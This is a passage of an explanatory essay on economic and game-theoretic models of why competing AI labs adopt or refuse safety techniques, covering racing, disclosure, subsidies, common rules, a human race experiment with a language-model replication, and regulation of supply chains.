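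How a provider charges also matters. A fee for each token, the unit of text that a model processes, adds to the customer's cost on every sale, so the customer sells less and therefore loses more than the provider receives. By Tsoy's formulas, a provider whose ten customers sell very similar products would capture only about 60% as much of the value of safety with token fees as with flat subscriptions. A lab that bills mostly by the token would therefore have a smaller n than one that sells subscriptions, even if their models and customers were the same.

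Having more customers has the opposite effect, because one safety improvement serves them all. Customers also do some of the safety work that the provider leaves undone, although each has to pay for its own training. Tsoy suggests that a government could subsidise the provider and recover part of the money by taxing the firms that benefit.

Tsoy's main model has no rival provider. If customers could switch, a lab might adopt a technique just to keep them, but it would also find it harder to charge them extra. Which effect is stronger probably varies by lab.

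### Dividing computing between safety and performance

So far each lab has chosen only whether to adopt. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let competing developers decide how much computing power to buy and how to divide it. A lab uses an amount X_p for performance and X_s for safety, which produce

performance: p = B × X_p^β

safety: s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ).

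B and A measure how productive the lab is at each kind of work, and β and α determine how quickly results improve with more computing. A more capable system is harder to make safe when θ is positive and easier to make safe when θ is negative.

The labs compete for one prize, worth 1. A lab's chance of winning, q, is its share of the total performance, so a lab with twice its only rival's performance wins two-thirds of the time. Its chance of not causing a disaster is s/(1 + s), which is 90% when s is 9. In the main version, each lab can cause a disaster independently, and the chance that nobody does, σ, is the product of the labs' separate chances. A disaster cancels the prize and costs the lab d. With computing priced at r, a lab's expected payoff is

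σq − (1 − σ)d − r(X_s + X_p).

For example, let two equal labs each have an s of 9, and let d be 0.5. The chance of avoiding disaster is 81%, and each lab's payoff before computing costs is 0.81 × 0.5 − 0.19 × 0.5 = 0.31. If one lab doubles its performance and θ is 1, its s halves and the chance of avoiding disaster falls to 74%. Its own payoff before computing costs still rises to 0.36 because it takes a larger share of the prize, while its rival's falls to 0.11.

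Jensen and colleagues first consider a rise in the price of computing. Identical labs then buy less of it for both safety and performance, which makes them safer only if θ is greater than α/β. If α and β are 0.5 and θ is 2, quadrupling both uses of computing doubles performance but halves s, so cheaper computing makes labs more dangerous even if they devote the same proportion of it to safety. If θ is 0.5, the same increase raises s by 41%, so a higher price would make labs less safe.

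In the paper's model, a large enough subsidy for one lab's computing makes a disaster as unlikely as one wishes, because the rival can no longer compete, which leaves the favoured lab free to be careful. Small subsidies can make a disaster more likely. The result for large subsidies also depends on the prize being fixed, since a lab that valued performance for its own sake would keep pursuing it even without competition.

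When one lab is more productive at improving performance, which lab it is safer to subsidize depends on how strongly safety and performance conflict. If the conflict is strong, it is safer to subsidize the more productive lab, because a wider lead reduces the pressure on it to cut corners. In one example, though, giving no subsidy was safest when the conflict was very strong. If the conflict is weak and every lab can cause a disaster, it is safer to subsidize the less productive lab and keep the race close.

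In the model, subsidising the more cautious lab is the better choice only in some cases. Jensen and colleagues call a lab cautious if it believes that A is low, meaning that safety is expensive. When only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better to help the cautious lab if its rival is far more complacent, but it can be better to help the complacent lab if their beliefs differ less. They also test a second definition, in which the cautious lab fears disaster more (a higher d). Subsidising the less cautious lab is then often safer, because the subsidy eases the pressure on that lab to race, and the cautious lab will not cut corners as much to catch up. These results are patterns found by solving the model numerically for many sets of values, and they have not been proved to hold in general.

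A shared safety technique would correspond to a higher A for every lab that adopts it. Jensen and colleagues don't solve that case. In their paper, A differs only in what the labs believe about it, and they leave the sharing of insights that raise productivity to future work.

Their equations do allow a simple version. Suppose two identical labs have α, β, θ and d all equal to 0.5, with the other values set so that each has a 90% chance of not causing a disaster. If a technique doubles A for both labs and they don't change their spending, the overall risk of disaster falls from 19% to about 10%. But the technique also makes safety cheaper to produce, so in the new equilibrium each lab cuts its safety spending by about 30% and spends about 18% more on performance. The risk then falls only to 12.5%, so adoption still makes both labs safer, but competition offsets part of the benefit.

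This calculation leaves out any direct loss of performance. If the technique also reduced B by the same proportion for both labs, the losses would cancel, as in the basic game. With θ above zero, the less capable systems would also be easier to make safe.

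## How being ahead or behind changes the choice

When the reward follows win rate, whether a lab is ahead or behind barely affects its decision. In the basic game, adopting alone cost the leading lab $40.7 million and the trailing lab $38.8 million, so the two had nearly the same incentive to refuse. Their incentives can differ greatly under a winner-take-all reward.

### A lead smaller than the cost

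Suppose the whole $1,000 million now goes to the first-place lab. The technique still lowers an adopter's score by 30 points, and n is $100 million for each lab. These values are also invented.

If the leading lab starts 100 points ahead, it keeps first place whatever either lab does, because it would still be 70 points ahead if it adopted alone. Adopting doesn't reduce either lab's ranking reward, so both adopt for any n above zero.

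If the leading lab starts only 20 points ahead, adopting alone puts it 10 points behind.

| Who adopts | Who ranks first | Leading lab's payoff | Trailing lab's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Leading lab | $1,000m | $0 |
| Leading lab only | Trailing lab | $100m | $1,000m |
| Trailing lab only | Leading lab | $1,000m | $100m |
| Both | Leading lab | $1,100m | $100m |

No row of this table is an equilibrium. If neither lab adopts the technique, the trailing lab might as well adopt it, since it is second anyway. The leading lab can then adopt it too without losing first place. But then the trailing lab can take first place by dropping the technique, and the leading lab has to drop it as well to get its place back, so neither lab is using it again.

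In the only remaining equilibrium, neither lab can predict the other's choice. The leading lab adopts 10% of the time and the trailing lab 90%. The trailing lab is sure of $100 million if it adopts. If it refuses, it gets $1,000 million, but only if the leading lab adopts. A 10% chance of $1,000 million is worth $100 million on average, so if the leading lab adopted any more often, the trailing lab would always refuse. The leading lab gains $100 million by adopting if the trailing lab also adopts, and loses $900 million if the trailing lab refuses, so it breaks even on adopting when the trailing lab adopts 90% of the time.

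The percentages can also describe how sure each lab is about the other's plans, since labs don't choose training methods at random. The leading lab rarely adopts the technique because it has first place to protect, while the trailing lab usually adopts it because it has little rank to lose. With a smaller n, the leading lab would adopt even less often and the trailing lab more often. The lab that ends up in first place probably has the most customers, but it is using the technique only 9% of the time.

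The order in which the labs decide can break the cycle. If the trailing lab adopts first and can't reverse that decision, the leading lab can safely follow. If the leading lab decides first, it refuses, and only the trailing lab adopts. A lab with a narrow lead is therefore badly placed to start a race to the top.

These results depend on how much more first place is worth than second. If first place brought $600 million and second place $400 million, each lab would adopt half the time. If the difference were less than n, both would always adopt. Both would also adopt under a win-rate reward, because a lab adopting alone at this gap would lose only about $43 million.

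### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a similar problem with higher stakes, in which several teams race to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

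A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety in equilibrium is

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1,

where Δ is the leader's lead in capability over the second team. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

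The leader doesn't choose more than 0.4 because the second team would then cut its own safety to win. Suppose the leader raised its safety to 0.6. Its score would fall, and the second team could win with any safety below 0.4. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.4 to the second team, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. When the leader's safety is 0.4, the second team would have to go below 0.2 to win. Winning would then be worth almost 0.2, and letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the second team has no reason to go that low.

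With an enmity of 1, the formula reduces to s = Δ, so the leader can give up exactly as much score as it leads by. A lab with a 100-point lead can therefore adopt the 30-point technique, but adoption is risky for a lab with a 20-point lead. When enmity is lower, the leader can give up more than its lead, because the second team would rather see a careful rival win than win recklessly itself. Jensen and colleagues use similar reasoning to find that subsidising the stronger lab can be safer.

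Sharing the prize also helps. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by the winner to give part of its gains to good causes. Teams then lose less by coming second, which affects their choices in the same way as lower enmity. Suppose the winner gives away half the prize, and every team values a donated dollar at 60 cents. In the example above, the effective enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.31, the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.64, and the chance of disaster drops to 36%. A smaller gap between the rewards for ranking first and second should relieve the pressure on labs in the same way.

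Armstrong and colleagues assume in their model that a disaster destroys everything for everyone, so even a team that cares only about itself has a strong reason to be careful. This assumption fits a single safety technique poorly, because a lab that refuses a filter usually risks much less.

### Whether it is safer to know where rivals stand

Labs can see from a public ranking how close their rivals are. Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases, in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. The table applies their formulas to two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere in a given range.

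| Enmity | Range of capability | Disaster risk if teams know nobody's capability | If they know only their own | If they know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first row, the danger always rises as teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only when both teams are weak. Teams that know each other's capabilities take big risks whenever those capabilities are close, even if both teams are strong. In the second row, when enmity is low and taking risks matters more than capability, teams are instead safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own. In both rows, teams are safest when they know no one's capability, including their own.

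These results assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption. They model two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, and give the state with the lower score some chance of winning. A state's chance is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)),

where the lead is the difference between the two scores and m is the race's decisiveness. This is the same kind of curve that converts Elo points into win rates. A higher m makes it steeper, and when m is infinite the higher score always wins, as in the earlier model.

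Telling states about each other's capabilities has two opposing effects. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut corners to get ahead. In most races the first effect is larger, so disclosure lowers the risk of disaster compared with each state knowing only its own capability. Highly decisive races are the exception. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9, disclosure becomes the more dangerous option once decisiveness (m) passes 6. When m is 6, if one of two evenly matched states lowers its safety by 0.5, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 95%.

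Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with races from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Better information might have prevented that race. In the satellite race, by contrast, new information intensified competition. The United States had given its programme a low priority until the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, and then launched its own satellite the following January. These cases don't test the argument, because there is only one race for each combination of a large or small gap with public or private information. Missile counts also measure how fast a country built, which may be a poor guide to how carefully it did so.

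For ranked labs, the answer depends on how they are rewarded. If a lab's reward follows its win rate, the contest is far from decisive. On Arena's scale, an m of 6 would let a lab gain about 1,040 points by giving up every precaution, so a 30-point technique is tiny by comparison. Labs then gain little by cutting corners, whether or not they can see each other's scores.

If the lab in first place takes everything, m is effectively infinite and the warning from Armstrong and colleagues applies. A leaderboard does the most harm when it reveals a close race between labs that badly want to beat each other, and the top of Arena's leaderboard has become much closer since 2024. In the 20-point example, the trailing lab can see from the published scores that it can take first place by dropping the technique, which it would otherwise have to guess.

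Showing close rivals as tied doesn't solve this by itself. Suppose a ranking treated labs within 40 points of each other as tied and split the reward between them. The leading lab could adopt alone and stay in the tie. But if the trailing lab adopted alone, it would fall 50 points behind and lose its half of the reward. The labs would still have no stable pair of choices, and the cycle would run in the opposite direction.

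Both models also take the prize as given. A public ranking probably creates part of the prize, because customers and investors can't reward the leading lab unless they know which one it is. Hiding the scores might therefore reduce the pressure on labs even in cases where, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the information itself makes them safer.

### A race between paid participants

In July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a study of how people behave in this kind of race. They recruited people online, paired them and asked each to run a company.

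In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved their company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps and earned more in that round, under the payoffs given earlier for this race. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company that had gone furthest by the end won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. Participants also received £2 for taking part and could earn up to £5 on top of that.

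Unsafe play carried a risk for the winner. With some probability, a company that won or tied lost everything it had earned in the race. That probability was the share of rounds in which it had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The rules imply these average earnings for players who make the same choice in every round:

| Maximum risk | Safe against a Safe rival | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Unsafe against an Unsafe rival |
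|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59.0 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59.0 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59.0 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, a player does better by choosing Unsafe, whether the rival chooses Safe or Unsafe. At 60% and 90%, a player choosing between these two options does best by matching the rival. Two Safe players also do far better than two Unsafe ones, especially at 90%.

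Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected each person's appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how that person played. Neither prediction held. Among the 338 participants in the main analysis, people in both groups played Unsafe about 56% of the time after the first round, and their choices between gambles did not predict how they played.

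The rate was 64% in the 10% group, but lower risk may not be the reason. Fernández Domingos and Han added that group after seeing that people were not behaving as their model had predicted. It also had a larger share of people from South Africa, at 69%, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two groups. The difference in play was not statistically significant in a regression that controlled for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk.

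They then looked for patterns they had not planned to test. The clearest was that people tended to follow their rivals. Among players who had just chosen Safe, those whose rival had chosen Unsafe were more likely to choose Unsafe next (a coefficient of 0.607, p = 0.002). For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either, that corresponds to a rise in the chance of choosing Unsafe from 50% to about 65%.

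The evidence on position is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, players were less likely to choose Unsafe the further ahead they were (−0.296 per step, p = 0.048). At that rate, a one-step lead would lower a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 43%. Without each player's first move, the estimate shrank to −0.238 and was no longer significant (p = 0.113). After a round in which a player had chosen Unsafe, being further ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play. A simpler regression that didn't separate these situations showed no sign that players who were ahead took fewer risks.

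Both patterns also weaken in the kind of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered, which allows some pairs to be more prone to Unsafe play than others. The coefficient for the rival's last move falls to 0.282, and neither that coefficient nor the one for position is quite significant. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from differences between pairs. The experiment moderately supports the idea that people match a rival's risks, but only weakly supports the claim in the paper's title.

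Any extra risk-taking by players who were behind may have a simpler explanation than the hope of catching up. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose could play Unsafe and collect the higher earnings without risk.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, a team that included Fernández Domingos and Han repeated the race with language models as the players. The team first reran the main regression on the human data and got almost identical coefficients, according to *Humans Are More Diverse*. That rules out a simple calculation error but adds no new evidence about people.

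The models differed widely in how often they played Unsafe. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano played it 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, while three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. The human average was 56%. GPT-5.4-nano was close to that average, but its sequences of moves were unlike those of most people. The researchers sorted the sequences into 11 common patterns. Human players appeared in all 11, while most of the models appeared in only a few.

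The models also differed in how they responded to rivals. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what both people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next. For GPT-5-nano, the best predictor was how far ahead or behind it was. In races with three to five players, it played Unsafe in 33% of decisions when it was last and in 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 87% and 84%, so position hardly mattered.

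When the prompt described GPT-5-nano's executive as fond of risk, the pattern reversed, and the model played Unsafe 63% of the time in the lead and 50% in last place. The most likely reason is that Unsafe play moves a company forward, so the leaders tend to be players who were already taking risks. The same problem affects the human results, because nobody randomly assigned participants to be ahead or behind.

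Models can also play this game without understanding it. When the researchers quizzed Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, about the race, it stated the rules correctly 97% of the time, but the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoffs only 17%. Its choices also changed when the researchers described the same game in different words. They did not run these tests on the seven models above, but the results are a good reason not to treat a language model's moves as a considered strategy, or to use models in place of human participants.

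### When trailing players take risks

The trailing lab in the 20-point example usually adopts the safety technique, which seems to contradict the idea that falling behind makes competitors reckless. The difference is whether taking a risk can change who comes first. When the leading lab has refused the technique, the trailing lab can't overtake it by refusing too, so it adopts and collects n. When the leading lab has adopted, the trailing lab can win by refusing, so it refuses. In the experiment, an Unsafe move always gained half a step on a rival who played Safe, so a player who was behind could use it to catch up in any round.

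The size of the gap matters for the same reason. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a state that is behind in a technology race and not very capable will not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, while a more capable state close behind a bitter rival will gamble. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that states compete less once they know they are far apart. Similarly, a lab 100 points behind can adopt a technique that lowers its score by 30 points without giving up any realistic chance of first place. A lab 20 points behind a leader that has already adopted the technique is a greater concern.

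Experiments with paid participants can test whether a model's incentives are enough to change how people act. Participants in this experiment had no history with their rivals and only a few pounds at stake, yet many still seem to have responded to an Unsafe move by choosing Unsafe themselves. That makes it more plausible that managers would do something similar, but it is very little evidence of how strongly a company would react. A company decides through boards, lawyers and safety teams over months, and it may worry about harm to outsiders, which the experiment left out. It also has more than one rival. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) found less unsafe development in simulations where some competitors had far more rivals than others.

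Participants also knew much more about each other than labs do. After every round, they saw the rival's last move, its progress and the risk it had built up. A lab can look up a rival's score, but it usually can't tell which training methods the rival used or dropped, so it may have nothing to copy. Every pair in the experiment had the same information, so the results can't show whether seeing a rival's position makes people take more risks. Hiding the rival's position from half the pairs would test that.

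## Shared risk, common rules and agreements among labs

In the basic game, only the lab that adopts a technique receives its private benefit, n. But some accidents would hurt every lab. If one company's model caused a disaster, governments might restrict all frontier AI, and customers might stop trusting any of it. A technique that makes such an accident less likely also benefits the adopter's rivals, but a lab that considers only its own interests has no reason to count that benefit. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the decision-maker.

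An example with invented values shows how this changes the basic game. The 100-point gap, the 30-point loss and the $1,000 million in ranking rewards stay the same. Using the technique costs a lab $10 million, and each adopter lowers the expected cost of an industry-wide accident by $30 million for each lab. An adopter's n is still $20 million, but its rival now gains $30 million as well.

| Who adopts | Leading lab's payoff | Trailing lab's payoff |
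|---|---|---|
| Neither | $640.1m | $359.9m |
| Leading lab only | $619.4m | $430.6m |
| Trailing lab only | $708.8m | $341.2m |
| Both | $690.1m | $409.9m |

Each lab still does better by refusing, whatever the other does. But if both adopted, each would now be $50 million better off, compared with $20 million when the benefits were purely private.

If only the leading lab adopts, the two labs together gain $50 million, but the leading lab loses $20.7 million and the trailing lab gains $70.7 million. The trailing lab gains $40.7 million in ranking reward and $30 million from lower risk. If rank brought no reward, the leading lab would adopt because it would gain $20 million from lower risk. It would also adopt if it had to count its rival's $30 million as its own, for example because it was liable for the rival's losses in an accident. Its benefit would then be $50 million, more than the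 $40.7 million it would lose in ranking reward.

Shared risk can also make labs want a rule requiring a technique that none of them would adopt on its own, even without a ranking. If the technique cost $50 million to use, n would be −$20 million and both labs would refuse. Under a common rule, each would pay $50 million and gain $60 million from the lower risk. An adopter ignores more of the total benefit when there are more labs. With ten labs, it would count only its own $30 million of a $300 million benefit.

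### Racing under a shared danger

The economist Li Gan separates the same two effects in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a model of how fast labs develop AI. It covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses what share of its computing to use for making AI more capable. Another 5% always goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a prize that makes up half of the industry's final value.

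Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival by about 1.08, the same effect as a 13-point lead on Arena's scale.

Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. Each extra 0.01 of cumulative hazard lowers a lab's expected payoff by about 1%. A month's delay gives safety research more time, but it lowers a lab's expected payoff by 0.25% because the money arrives later, and by another 2.5% because the lab is less likely to win. A lab that delays alone makes only its own models safer, and they account for a third of the danger. It will therefore delay alone only if a month's delay at all three labs would lower cumulative hazard by at least 3 × 0.0275, or about 0.083.

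Under a common rule, every lab arrives a month later, so nobody's chance of winning changes, and the danger falls at all three labs. The delay is then worthwhile if it lowers cumulative hazard by just 0.0025. For N labs, these two thresholds are

racing: Nr + κ(N − 1)π

common rule: r,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start helps, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value.

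| Case | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs race, but each counts all the danger it creates | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Arriving early does not help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule that can delay arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

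Everything in the first row is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then assumed that racing labs spend half their computing on capability research, and set κ to a value at which they would choose to spend that much. The other rows follow from those assumptions, and Gan calls the whole calibration illustrative.

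In this model, the common rule nearly stops capability research because labs lose little by waiting. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do, and safety research continues in the meantime. The labs' payoffs exclude what customers pay during the takeoff, and the model leaves out the public's benefit from better AI. A rule that delayed AI by four years would therefore face far more opposition than the model suggests. The version limited to 12 months is easier to imagine, but it still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

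If Gan removes the contest for the prize first, that alone closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule, so the contest looks like the main problem. If Gan first makes each lab count all the danger it creates, the contest accounts for only 39%. The average is 65%. As in the adoption example, the two effects reinforce each other, and neither alone would make labs race at the assumed speed.

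If the chance of catastrophe under racing is lower, at 25%, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%, and the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44%. If the chance under racing is below about 12%, no value of κ makes labs choose to use exactly half their computing for research, because impatience and the danger to others that they don't count already lead them to use more. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% to 10%. Those surveys didn't ask about a full-speed takeoff, which is presumably more dangerous, but many researchers might still choose inputs for which this calibration doesn't work.

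### When labs respond to safety by speeding up

A government could require more safety work without limiting speed. Gan finds that requiring every lab to spend 25% of its computing on safety instead of 5% would cut the chance of catastrophe under racing from 75% to 53.6%. The chance would fall further if the labs didn't respond by putting all their remaining computing into capability research. A common rule that also set the share for that research would bring the chance down to 4.1%.

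The response is probably too strong, since it leaves no computing for customers. Real labs need customer revenue to pay for computing, and they can't rise in Arena's rankings without running models for its visitors.

Gan also considers more productive safety research, which is closer to a shared safety technique. A 25% increase in productivity at every lab would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs kept to their original speed. But they would respond by raising the share of computing they devote to capability research from 50% to 61%, and the chance would end up at 66%. The faster race cancels about a quarter of the benefit, much as competition offset part of the benefit in the model by Jensen and colleagues. Labs therefore have reason to expect less from a shared technique, but little reason to reject it, since the risk still falls.

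The takeoff lengths apply only to speed, but the reasoning behind them applies directly to a technique that delays a lab's release. With Gan's value of κ, a 2.3-month delay would hurt a lab's odds as much as the 30-point loss in the basic game. If a technique lowers scores without delaying release, the division into a lost prize and an uncounted benefit still holds, but the numbers differ.

### One lab's restraint

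If one of Gan's three labs slows to the speed of the common rule on its own, the other two cut the share of computing they use for research from 50% to 35%, because they have lost a serious competitor for the prize. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This drop is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve.

Most of the shortfall comes from the two labs that are still racing. If they had not slowed, the chance would have been about 61%, so their slowing removed only another four percentage points. Adopting a safety technique has the same limit. If one lab of three uses one, the other two remain as dangerous as before unless they adopt it too, and in the basic game they have little reason to.

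Rivals may not slow down when one lab does. In Gan's model, they respond to a small slowdown by speeding up if the prize is less than three times the value a lab keeps without winning. The prize is exactly three times that value in the main calibration, so a small slowdown by one lab has no effect on the others. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds instead that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. The two models differ in what a firm gives up by slowing down. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, so a slower rival frees a firm to spend more on safety. Gan's labs spend a fixed share on safety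 and can respond only by changing their speed.

### Publishing every discovery

Gan finds that complete openness would slow labs to the speed that the common rule would set. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, all three would work from the same knowledge, and research would no longer improve a lab's chance of winning the prize. Each lab's research would also advance all three labs and add to the danger they shared, so a lab would weigh the benefit of going faster against all of the added danger instead of a third of it.

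Real publication falls short of this. A lab that delayed publishing by a few months would get a few months' head start, and any research it kept private would bring back the incentive to race. Gan also leaves out that published findings would reach foreign competitors.

The result does not extend to publishing safety techniques. Publication lets rival labs adopt a technique, but a rival can still rise in the ranking by refusing it, because the labs' models remain different and customers still choose between them.

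### The number of labs

In Gan's model, each lab races harder as more labs join. Two labs spend 11% of their computing on capability research, three spend 50%, and four or five spend the maximum of 95%. This happens because each extra lab is another rival to take the prize from, and because each lab's share of the danger shrinks. The second effect depends on Gan's assumption that the total danger at a given speed stays the same however many labs there are. If each lab instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, individual labs may slow down as more join, but total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

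Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar conclusion when firms divide a fixed pool of resources. With more firms, more of the pool goes to speed and less to safety. They also find that above a critical number of firms, firms race even though each expects the arrival of artificial general intelligence to leave it worse off. A firm that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by the others, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. Giving every firm more resources always speeds up the race, but it lowers the danger when there are fewer firms than the critical number and raises it when there are more.

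Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News that a firm may support industry-wide rules because they relieve the pressure to keep up with rivals, which is also why a hockey player might want a helmet rule.

More competitors don't always make matters worse. In Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, the danger depends entirely on the most reckless developer, so a careful one can't reduce it alone. Every player in equilibrium is therefore as reckless as the others. Loosening a restriction slightly improves a player's chance of winning in proportion to

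(N − 1)/N²,

which is 0.25 with two players, 0.16 with five and 0.09 with ten. In a crowded contest, a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins. Two players are then the worst number, as long as the most reckless one would gain less by winning than it would lose in a catastrophe.

Which model fits a safety technique depends on how harm happens. If each lab without the technique adds its own chance of an accident, Gan's model fits better, and each additional adopter lowers the shared risk. If a criminal can do the same damage with any unprotected model, the danger depends on the least protected lab, as in Polborn's model. A lab would then gain almost no shared safety by adopting the technique while any rival remained unprotected, which makes a common rule more valuable and voluntary adoption less likely.

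### Two firms that watch each other

In Gan's model, each lab chooses a speed once and keeps it, so no lab can punish another for racing. That assumption is important to Gan's conclusion that a voluntary pledge to slow down would fail. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and danger arises only when the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge. A firm earns more as its own models improve and less as its rival's models improve, and a disaster ends both firms' profits.

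Suppose the profits of two evenly matched firms would grow by 20% a year if both raced and by 10% a year if both kept pace with safety knowledge. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, both firms do better by racing if the danger is equivalent to a constant hazard below 10% a year. Above that level, they would prefer to hold back together, although racing may remain an equilibrium.

Fudenberg and Koh find three ranges of danger:

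- When the danger is low, the firms race.
- When it is intermediate, racing is an equilibrium and so is a safe pace, so the result depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can keep to a safe pace without a government.

In the safe equilibrium, two firms that are level with each other advance only as fast as safety knowledge does. If one gets ahead, the other races to catch up, while the leader stops some distance above the safe level and waits. Faster progress in safety, greater danger and more patient firms all make a safe pace easier to sustain. But if the danger is low enough, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety knowledge advances almost as fast as the firms could.

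This is more encouraging than Gan's result because the firms can see and respond to each other's moves. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's newest models stay hidden, earn no profit and create no danger until the firm deploys them. A firm can then build a lead in secret, which makes a safe pace harder to sustain. The longer the delay before deployment, the bigger the lead by the time its rival responds.

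This problem is worse for labs that adopt a safety technique on the understanding that others will too, because a rival's training methods can stay hidden even after deployment. Fudenberg and Koh's argument for transparency about internal models therefore applies even more strongly to safety techniques.

### How a weak standard can backfire

Governments could set a minimum safety standard instead of relying on labs to watch one another, but its effect depends on who has to meet it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. The developer acts first, and either can make the product safer. Safer products earn more revenue, which the two share.

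In an invented example using their equations, the final product earns 2 for each unit of safety, two firms split the revenue evenly, and each pays a cost equal to the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each firm adds half a unit, so the product has one unit of safety and each firm earns 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

Suppose the government requires the specialist's product to have a safety of at least 0.8. The developer can stop spending on safety, because the law forces the specialist to make up the difference. The product's safety falls to 0.8. The developer earns 0.8, more than before, while the specialist does all the safety work and earns only 0.8 − 0.64 = 0.16. Any minimum between 0.75 and 1 lowers safety in this way. A lower minimum has no effect, because the developer would lose too much revenue by letting safety fall that far.

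Setting a minimum for both firms avoids the problem. If the developer must reach 0.6 and the final product 1.2, each firm adds 0.6 and earns 1.2 − 0.36 = 0.84. The product is safer and both firms are better off than without regulation, just as hockey players are better off with a league rule. Each firm had been spending too little because it paid the full cost of its own safety work but received only half of the resulting revenue.

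Tsoy's model of a provider and its customers has a similar supply chain but does not produce this effect. The customers choose freely how much to spend on safety, so the provider can't rely on a legal minimum to make them cover the safety spending it leaves out.

The danger for ranked labs is a rule that applies only to the companies building products on their models. A lab could respond by dropping a safety technique and leaving the safety work to those companies. If the technique had been lowering the lab's score, the lab would also rise in the rankings. Laufer and colleagues don't model competition between labs, so their result is not evidence that a weak standard applied to every lab would backfire.

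### The White House Accord

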